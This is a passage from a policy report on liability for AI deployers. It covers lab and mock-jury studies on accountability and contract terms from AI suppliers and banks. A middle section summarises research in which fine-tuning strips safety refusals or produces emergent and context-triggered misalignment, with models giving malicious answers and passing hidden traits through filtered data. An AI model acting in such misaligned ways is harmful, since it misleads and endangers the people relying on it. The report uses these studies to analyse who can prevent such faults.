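| Bank lending, 1996 | Liability only for lenders that take over management | Borrowers polluted more and invested less in abatement | All the affected plants were in one region |
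| Parent companies, 1998 | Liability only for parents that run the plant or abuse the corporate form | Subsidiaries polluted more and improved their processes less | Supervision not measured |
| Online services, 1995 | Liability for a service that moderates | Unknown | One trial court's ruling, overridden within nine months |
| Online services, 1996 | Protection with or without moderation | Moderation grew | No comparison group, and many other causes |
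| Franchisors and work platforms | Training and control count as evidence of employment | Reported less training; gave up some control over prices | Mostly companies' own accounts |

Companies tended to reduce their involvement where involvement itself made them liable, and to take less care where the law lifted their liability. The evidence that they took less care is much better. It comes from two studies with comparison groups and several checks, although both cover American factories in the 1990s and rely on the same federal database of toxic releases. The evidence that they reduced their involvement is mostly surveys, lobbying and single episodes. The quality of the evidence differs partly because factories must report their toxic releases, whereas nobody keeps a public register of loans that banks refused or training that franchisors never gave.

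The banks fit the pattern least well. Fleet Factors is the best-known American example of liability for involvement, yet borrowers were cleaner under that rule than after Congress replaced it. One explanation is that a bank with a large loan to a factory could hardly avoid some influence over it. Unless it refused the loan, its best protection was to make sure the borrower handled its waste properly. A parent company was even less able to avoid influence over its subsidiary. Prodigy, by contrast, could easily have switched off its screening software and continued to sell its forum service.

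Deployers of AI also differ in how much they would give up by avoiding liability. A hospital like the one in Aarau could avoid a rule about fine-tuning almost as easily as Prodigy could have stopped moderating. A company that trains its models as heavily as Thomson Reuters does would give up far more, and is more likely to respond as the banks did with the borrowers they kept.

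## Controlled experiments on accountability and care

Researchers who compare factories or banks before and after a legal change can never be sure that nothing else changed. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to liability rules at random. But the participants are usually students, the stakes are a few euros, and the task is much simpler than running an AI model.

### Liability games in the laboratory

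Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, ran the laboratory experiment closest to the economists' case of a single deployer. They recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, of whom 180 qualified for the main game through an arithmetic task. These 180 each started with 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and a student could pay one token to cut the chance to 1%. The game lasted up to ten rounds.

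Students in one group owed nothing after an accident. Under strict liability, students had to compensate the victim as far as their tokens allowed. Under fault-based liability, they had to do so only if they had not paid for safety in that round. A purely self-interested player would never pay for safety in the first group and would always pay in the other two.

| Rule | Average share of rounds with safety spending | Students who almost always paid | Students who almost never paid |
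|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Strict liability | 66% | 37% | 8% |
| Fault-based liability | 70% | 43% | 10% |

Liability clearly increased care, but only by 16 to 20 percentage points, whereas theory predicts 100. The difference between strict and fault-based liability could easily be due to chance. Low stakes may explain part of the weak response, since under strict liability each token spent on safety saved only 1.2 to 1.6 tokens in expected compensation, a net gain of 3 to 10 cents.

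Liability mostly changed the behaviour of students who rated themselves as more selfish. Without liability, they spent less on safety than other students, but this difference disappeared under either liability rule. If companies behave more like the selfish students than the considerate ones, liability should affect them more than it affected the average student.

Angelova and colleagues also varied whether students could pay for the harm in full. Students who could cover a loss of 30 tokens took about as much care as students whose victims lost 50, which was more than any of them could pay. But every student had at least 35 tokens when deciding, and by the game's formulas a player should stop paying for safety only with fewer than 25 tokens under strict liability, or fewer than 20 under the fault-based rule. The experiment therefore does not show that limited assets are harmless, because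 it did not test anyone like the small clinic that can pay only a fifth of the harm it causes.

In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, Jacob, Lambert and Garcia found that players who could not pay their share of the damages invested too little in safety. In their game, two firms cause the harm together, as a developer and deployer might. Which rule for dividing the damages works better depends on how much each firm can pay relative to the other.

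Laboratory evidence does not settle whether strict or fault-based liability produces more care. Angelova and colleagues contrast their result with a 1990 experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter, a 35-round game with no real victim. In that game, care stayed steady under a well-chosen fault standard but started too high under strict liability and ended too low. *Laws and Norms* suggests instead that strict liability does more than fault-based liability to stop people imposing losses on strangers. It also tested penalties too weak to deter a self-interested player, and concludes that liability rules strengthen considerate behaviour. On that evidence, a liability rule may affect conduct partly because people learn from it what others expect of them.

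Students in Jena could choose how careful to be but could not give up the risky activity. The results are therefore relevant to whether a deployer would monitor a customised model, but not to whether the deployer would go back to the base model. Angelova and colleagues suggest an experiment on activity levels as a next step.

### Whether accountable people check the computer

Supervising a model mostly means checking its output, which people do badly when the output is usually right. For *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although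 they knew that their other instruments were always accurate.

These students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Warning doctors that a drafting model makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them look for those mistakes. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, so banning the aid would have reduced accuracy.

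Psychologists then tested whether accountability helps. Accountability in these experiments usually means that people expect to justify their performance to someone, but would not have to pay damages. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors of both types when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

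Accountability did not have the same effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator, which had no significant effect on their performance. In both groups, pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots were not randomly assigned to feel this way, however, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals who already answer for their work may gain little from another reminder, and doctors are more like pilots than like students in this respect.

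*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors identifying targets, but not if they were held accountable. The accountable students may have checked the aid's advice more carefully or just ignored it.

An experiment on whether liability improves supervision has to count how often people reject both good and faulty outputs. Suppose a model drafts 100 discharge notes and ten are faulty. A doctor who signs everything lets all ten through, while one who refuses to use the model avoids its ten mistakes but loses 90 good drafts. Checking means rejecting faulty drafts more often than good ones. If liability makes doctors reject both equally often, they are using the model less without supervising it any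 better.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, of which a current AI got 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's leading answers made them much more accurate where the AI was right but did not meaningfully help where it was wrong. People adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. Participants faced no liability, so the experiment measures the problem that a liability rule would have to overcome.

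### Jurors and doctors who overrule AI

Doctors who expect to be blamed for overruling a model have a reason not to check it closely. Mock-jury studies test whether that expectation is realistic. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed responses from 1,356. Each participant read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

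In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study, in which higher ratings mean less blame, with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

| Participants | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts unusual dose | Rejects unusual dose |
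|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice. But that doctor also gave the patient an unusual dose, so the low rating combines two reasons for blame. It is cleaner to compare doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support. In 2020, the AI's support raised Americans' ratings of the doctor by 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023, it raised them by only 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues call their American result a replication. The effect was in the same direction, but about two-thirds smaller. Both teams excluded many respondents, so differences between the samples may explain some of the fall.

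The results for radiologists are easier to relate to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient if no AI was involved, 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. Participants who learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong were more lenient toward the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, this information cut support for the patient from a half to a third.

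A deployer can supply such an error rate only if it monitors its model. Monitoring records can therefore help a defendant, whereas Arlen and Kraakman were concerned with records that help the other side. But the records may not help the party that keeps them. An error rate that excuses the doctor for trusting the model could also help the patient show that the hospital should not have been using it.

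Jurors also consider how the doctor used the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up in which 282 people considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist looked at the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it, and the patient's injury was the same in both versions. About 75% blamed the radiologist after one reading and 53% after two, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

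A hospital could respond to this by having its radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's, which may well improve diagnosis. It could also require a cursory second look to impress a jury. The mock jurors could not tell these two responses apart, because they learned how many readings there had been but not how attentive the radiologist was. As Dari Mattiacci and Parisi would predict, people are likely to put more effort into the precautions that a court can see.

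Doctors can also protect themselves by practising defensively. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) cites research showing that perceived legal risk changes which tests doctors order and how often they refer patients to specialists. With AI, practising defensively may mean following the model or refusing to. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of the 20 health professionals interviewed worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. One family doctor would feel comfortable only if the technology company took the liability. Two of the 20 saw a legal advantage in AI tools because they may document the reasons for a decision better.

 

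These are interviews, so they cannot show how many doctors would actually refuse. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors and AI, found that only 3% of the studies it covered mentioned malpractice.

Using an AI to catch mistakes may not spread the blame either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people judged human advisers who worked with an AI assistant. Even when the AI visibly corrected the adviser's errors, the effects were mainly on trust in the adviser. The experiment measured trust, not legal responsibility, but it suggests that the person who deals with the customer will still be the obvious one to blame.

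### An experiment on deployers

The students, pilots and doctors in these experiments made decisions as individuals, and none of them could retrain the system they were using. A company decides whether to fine-tune a model and how much to spend on monitoring it, usually after several people, including lawyers, have discussed the costs. Tobia et al. and Tacconelli et al. caution that their results do not show whether a hospital should introduce AI.

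A better experiment would use small teams of people who adapt AI models for a living. Each team would get a base model, a budget and a set of notes to draft, and could leave the model alone, fine-tune it, or fine-tune it and pay for monitoring. The experimenters would randomly assign one of four rules:

- The developer always pays for harm.
- The team is strictly liable only if it fine-tunes.
- The team is strictly liable whether or not it fine-tunes.
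- The team is liable only if it fine-tunes and monitors too little.

If the economic models are right, teams that are strictly liable only after fine-tuning will keep the base model more often than teams that are strictly liable whether or not they fine-tune. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the jump in liability. Claimants could use the monitoring logs of half the teams under each rule, to test whether fear of creating evidence reduces monitoring. The experimenters would measure errors on cases that the teams never see, so that a team could not appear safe by failing to check for errors.

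A developer with many hospital customers could run a more realistic version. It would promise randomly chosen hospitals that it would keep reimbursing them for claims after they fine-tuned its model. The other hospitals would lose that protection as soon as they fine-tuned it. Independent doctors would review a sample of notes from every hospital, including those that kept the base model. Distinguishing a 3% error rate from a 1% rate would take roughly 800 notes in each group, and more in practice because notes from the same hospital tend to share faults. Patients in both groups would have the same rights to compensation, since the contract would decide only whether the developer reimburses the hospital.

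## What fine-tuning studies show about who can foresee and prevent harm

Making a hospital or developer liable for a model improves care only if that party can find the model's faults and do something about them. Studies of fine-tuning are relevant to both parties because they measure how a model behaves before and after further training.

### Safety lost by accident

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that customers could weaken this training without meaning to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst rating.

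| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama-2 tests used Meta's recommended training method, so a deployer could follow the developer's instructions and still end up with a less safe model. Faster training in smaller batches generally did more damage. The damage was worst in categories such as malware and fraud, so a deployer that spot-checked other kinds of request might have noticed little. Adding examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

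Later studies mostly agree. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same effect in several families of downloadable models, and that harmless medical, legal or programming data can cause it.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from four small models. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the training data and then declined. After five passes, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before training, and one gave fewer. The last version was usually the most accurate at its task, so a deployer would probably choose it. The figures in the table above come from a single pass, which may explain some of the difference. However, Qi and colleagues suspected that heavily trained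 models give fewer harmful answers partly because they get worse at answering anything.

The choice of safety test can also reverse the result. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same Canadian institute, found that seemingly trivial changes to the training setup could shift the results. Two competent experts in a lawsuit could therefore test the same hospital's model and disagree about whether fine-tuning had made it less safe.

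Refusal rates matter little to the hospital in any case, since nobody asks software that drafts discharge notes for help with malware. Tests of medical models are more relevant:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, gave Qwen3-8B a score of 5.60 and a medically fine-tuned version 4.50. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85.
- *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared judgments on 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. Qwen3-8B gave biased judgments in six pairs and its medical version in 13, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance.
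- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe. It concludes that keeping a model safe takes deliberate design.

None of these tests measures how many drugs are missing from a discharge note. In Aarau, fine-tuning improved the notes, but a model can get better at its main task while getting worse at things its owner does not check.

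### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also causes it. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

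Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on correct advice or secure code. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. Ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on mostly sound old notes therefore has little reason to expect it to become malicious. But subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is less likely to catch, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

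These thresholds may be too optimistic, because a model can be misaligned only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the team replaced the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" with a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation. Under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on the ordinary test, compared with 22.3% when it was instructed to lay out its answers like code.

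The same problem affects other reassuring results. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original experiments found no misalignment when users had asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues did find misalignment in GPT-4.1 when their test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations and still got misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code.

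If a hospital fine-tunes a model on poor records from one ward, the model might likewise pass general tests but fail on that ward's patients. The best test cases resemble the training data, which the hospital knows far better than the developer does. A developer that never sees the data can't write those tests.

### What the base model contributes

The same training data can affect one base model badly and another hardly at all. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight downloadable models on each of 13 data sets designed to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the same subject as the training data.

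If *r* is the share of bad answers before training and *r′* the share afterwards, their measure is:

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model whose share of bad answers rises from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because that 40-point rise is half of the 80 points possible. A model whose share does not change scores 0.

| Base model | Average score over 13 data sets |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
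| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights, which had no clear relationship with the score. For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, and its score stayed near zero. The bad answers were therefore necessary for the effect, but the strength of the effect depended heavily on the base model.

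The figures at both ends of the table need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method did not reach some of its parts, so another method might affect it more. Each combination of model and data also had only one training run.

Other studies suggest why base models differ. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that fine-tuning strengthens and matched them to web pages of the kind developers use to train base models. In these pages, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on bad data normally gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking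 one such pattern during training reduced this to zero, while blocking a random one left it at 27.5%. The deployer's data seems to bring out something that the developer's training had already put in the model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well it would do on particular questions afterwards. A developer, or anyone else with the weights, could in principle use these predictions as a warning, but customers of a hosted service have no access to the internal activity needed to make them.

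A base model can also pass on ordinary defects. The models that Domingues and colleagues used gave bad answers on the deception tests 46% to 70% of the time before any fine-tuning. Anyone who tested only the finished product would blame the deployer for all the bad answers.

Even a well-meant choice by the developer can limit what a deployer can achieve. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) trained over 10,000 small image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background, which stood in for a trait such as race or sex. Some of the base models had been trained with a penalty on one kind of unfairness. Fine-tuning could undo this, but the stronger the original penalty, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the final product. The developer's choice of fairness rule affected that trade-off more than the fine-tuner's did.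 These classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### What each party can do

Who can take a precaution depends largely on who holds the weights.

| Precaution | Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Both | Deployer |
| Changing the training method | Mainly the developer | Deployer |
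| Testing the finished model | Both | Deployer |
| Examining its internal activity | Developer | Deployer, if it has the skill |
| Checking outputs against real cases | Deployer | Deployer |
| Repairing the weights | Developer | Deployer |

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can take nearly every precaution except judging whether an output is right for a particular patient. It can add safety examples to every customer's data and refuse to release a model that fails its tests. Qi and colleagues point out that a developer of downloadable models can only require such checks in its licence, which is difficult to enforce.

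Screening is the weakest of these precautions. The data sets that damaged GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 contained nothing for a filter to catch. Screening also requires the developer to read customers' data, which is why the Aarau hospital trained its model in-house. Filters can also miss problems that come from another model's bad behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned, had it write lists of numbers, and deleted any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment. Checking each example for errors may therefore not be enough when a deployer trains on text from another AI model.

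A model's internal activity can reveal problems that tests miss. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters. The pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed every misalignment test. OpenAI could find this pattern because, unlike its customers, it had some of GPT-4o's original training data and access to the model's internal activity.

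A developer that releases its weights can still publish how the model responds to further training. It could follow Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, which uses standard data sets, harmless versions for comparison, and scores for several kinds of behaviour. A hospital could then choose a base model that is less likely to go wrong when trained further. The result for Qwen3.8 suggests that developers should also name the training methods they tested, because a good score with one method might not hold for another.

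The deployer has some technical options. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting and adapts training methods that help models retain what they learned earlier. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) proposes selecting training examples to control unintended changes to the model's other behaviour. Seth and colleagues collect more than 30 methods in a software library. Some repair a finished model in seconds but need its weights and earlier versions for reference. Others replace the original training and take hours.

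Seth and colleagues think that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, since the damage is in the fine-tuned model, not the base model. This is convincing for a company that trains downloaded weights and employs people who understand them. It is less convincing for a small clinic that uploads a file to a hosted service, because the host holds the weights and did the training.

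In 2025, Fraser and colleagues thought that most well-intentioned developers of fine-tuned models probably did not know that fine-tuning had made their models less safe. Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each published study. A deployer may be unable to predict which fault will appear, but it can predict that fine-tuning might cause one, and a careful deployer would test for faults. The developer can predict this too, and a court could reasonably expect it to warn its customers.

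### Tracing a failure to one party

Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, because nobody can look at a finished model and separate the contributions of the companies that made it. Asking each company to explain its own part does not solve this, because in the researchers' calculations small errors in each explanation can compound along the chain. A court would do better to test how the outcome differs when one company's contribution is changed at a time.

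Suppose the hospital's model omits the blood thinner in 10 of 100 attempts at the same note, and the base model, given the same instructions, omits it in two. Repeated attempts matter because these models can answer the same question differently. The hospital's training appears to account for eight of the ten omissions, though being confident of the exact share would take more than 100 attempts.

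This comparison does not show what was wrong with the training. To find out, an expert could correct the hospital's old notes and train the base model again. If the extra omissions disappear, the notes caused them. The expert could also train a different base model on the original notes. If that model rarely omits the drug, the hospital's base model was unusually fragile. Domingues and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. Each version needs several training runs because chance affects the result. Training the 10-billion-weight model from the earlier example once on 2,000 notes would take roughly an hour on one modern AI chip, so the cost should not prevent a court from ordering these tests.

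Sometimes the expert can eliminate all eight extra omissions either by correcting the notes or by changing the base model. Each party then caused all eight, in the sense that they would not have happened without its contribution. Further testing cannot divide the omissions between the parties, so the court would have to use some other ground, such as which party could have prevented them more cheaply.

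The tests also cannot show who should have noticed the defect. If the base model omits the drug as often as the fine-tuned one, the defect came from the developer, but the hospital might have found it by checking a few hundred notes.

All of this depends on records that somebody has to keep from the start:

- the exact version of the base model, with its instructions and settings;
- the training data and the training settings;
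- every version of the model that the hospital put into use;
- the results of the same tests before and after training;
- each note's input and output, with the version that wrote it.

Keeping every version of a model that retrains itself every night can be practical. Many deployers use a method that leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, typically less than 1% of its size. For a model with 10 billion weights, a 1% add-on takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, so a year of nightly versions would take up about 73 gigabytes. The hospital would also have to save each day's corrections, which contain patient data and need proper protection.

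Customers of a hosted service cannot keep the weights, and the host may withdraw the base model before a dispute reaches court. OpenAI is already closing its fine-tuning service. Unless the contract requires the host to preserve both the base and fine-tuned models, the customer's best substitute is to run a few hundred typical inputs through the base model before training starts and save the answers.

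## What AI suppliers, customers and insurers now do

Large AI suppliers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to pay the customer's legal costs and damages if someone sues over a model's output. Customers who fine-tune a model can often keep this cover, but they risk losing it if they switch off the supplier's filters. The indemnity applies to copyright and similar claims, so it would not cover a hospital sued over a patient's stroke.

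### Copyright cover for customised models

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer that fine-tunes a model keeps the cover as long as it had the right to use its training files. It loses the cover if it ignores or disables relevant filters, citations or safety features, or if it uses the output in combination with other companies' products. The last exclusion could be very wide, since a hospital arguably combines products in this way whenever it copies a draft into its records system.

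Microsoft likewise protects customers who customise a model with data they had the right to use, provided they leave the safety systems on. It also requires some of them to test. According to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer that builds an application on the Azure OpenAI service must:

- instruct the model to avoid infringing copyright;
- run tests designed to detect other people's content in the output, and deal with any significant continuing reproduction;
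- keep a report of the results and the fixes, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises;
- keep certain filters on if the application generates text or code.

The testing rule resembles Arlen and Kraakman's proposal to lower penalties for companies that investigate themselves. It also makes test records more valuable to the company that keeps them, because a customer without a report has to pay for its own defence. In the earlier examples, a deployer without records often escaped paying.

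But the cover is all or nothing, and customers don't have to prove that they met the conditions until a claim arrives, so a customer could wrongly believe for years that it is covered. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, expected few customers to meet the conditions. Suppliers can also withdraw the promise. According to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, in June 2026 Microsoft removed the copyright commitment from Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, without announcing it.

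Google Cloud covers generally available versions of named base models, including Gemini, but does not specify in its list whether it also covers tuned versions. In making this promise, it also assumes that the customer follows responsible AI practices.

In 2025, Amazon's cloud terms excluded from cover any claim that would not have arisen without the customer's fine-tuning or other modification. This is a contractual form of liability for added risk. To keep the cover, customers would need to show that the base model produced the same infringing text, so they would have good reason to record the base model's answers.

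| Supplier | Copyright cover after fine-tuning | What the customer must keep in place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Continues if the customer had rights to its training files | Relevant filters, citations and safety features |
| Microsoft | Continues if the customer had rights to its data | Safety systems and, for configurable services, tests and a report |
| Google Cloud | Not specified in its list of covered services | Responsible AI practices |
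| Amazon (2025 terms) | Lost for claims that the fine-tuning caused | Filters and other tools that Amazon provides |

Downloaded weights often come with no cover. Mistral released Mixtral, the model used in Aarau, under the Apache licence, which disclaims liability as far as the law allows.

### Contracts and injured patients

For physical injury, suppliers' standard terms instead require the customer to protect the supplier against claims. OpenAI's general services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer solely responsible for checking that output is accurate and suitable. If a patient sued OpenAI over the hospital's drafting software, the hospital would have to cover OpenAI's costs and damages. If the hospital itself had a claim against OpenAI over a faulty model, it could normally recover no more than it had paid in the previous twelve months.

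Microsoft goes further for what it calls high-risk use, where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The customer must pay all damages and legal fees from claims over that use, including claims that Microsoft was strictly liable or designed the service negligently. The usual limits on liability do not apply. This clause probably covers a tool that drafts discharge notes, because a patient can die if the notes omit a blood thinner.

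Neither company makes these promises depend on further training, so the hospital owes the same protection whether it fine-tunes the model or only gives it instructions. OpenAI applies a similar rule to the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build from instructions and documents. Between OpenAI and the user, the user alone is responsible for any output based on that material.

If courts enforce such terms, they remove much of the jump in liability that made the deployer in the economic example go back to the base model. The hospital pays either way, so it has a reason to customise and monitor whenever claimants can trace the harm. But in the two-party example, the developer invested in a more robust model only if it bore at least two-thirds of the damages. Under Microsoft's clause, the supplier bears none unless the hospital cannot pay or a court refuses to enforce the clause.

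The terms also make the customer responsible for monitoring but give little detail about how to do it. Users of OpenAI's agents must provide oversight "appropriate to the task" and review what the agents do. Hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and not rely mainly on its output for decisions about a patient. Unlike Microsoft's copyright rule, these clauses do not require a test report, so a hospital could formally comply by telling its doctors to be careful.

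### Banks and customers' agents

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear the losses. The warning concerned agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse.

JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, supports the report and predates the warning. It treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally. The customer is responsible even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority. The customer must also monitor the agent, and the bank will not automatically check whether the agent's transactions are predictable or appropriate.

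This puts the duty to monitor on the customer, who is worst placed to do it and may not see a bad transfer until the money has gone. The bank sees every transfer before it leaves, and under the same agreement it already reviews scheduled transfers internally, including for fraud. Meta, unlike the customer, can test and correct its agent.

As well as relying on its terms, JPMorgan is blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the block on 13 October and said the agents were too risky for clients and for the bank. Customers can still share data through approved services. The bank would have had less reason to block the agents if its terms had fully protected it.

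Other banks withdrew too. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise. Large companies rarely link a decision to hold back so openly to uncertainty about liability. But banks have another motive, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Several security incidents involving agents had also occurred that year. The announcements do not show how much each reason mattered.

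Banks can also restrict an activity without banning it. Hong describes how Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. The assistants can prepare trades, which the customer has to approve one by one, but cannot make payments or withdraw money.

Bank terms that make customers bear losses from AI agents may not last. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 2026) reports that California is examining whether large banks are shifting these losses unfairly. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. Federal rules already hold customers responsible for the actions of anyone they have given access, until they tell the bank to stop, but Congress and regulators wrote those rules with people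 in mind.

### What insurers exclude and what they test

Some insurers now exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest of these to a company's general liability policy, the policy does not cover injuries arising from generative AI. An exclusion that W. R. Berkley drafted in 2025 for policies covering directors and professional services is even wider, and applies to almost any use or development of AI.

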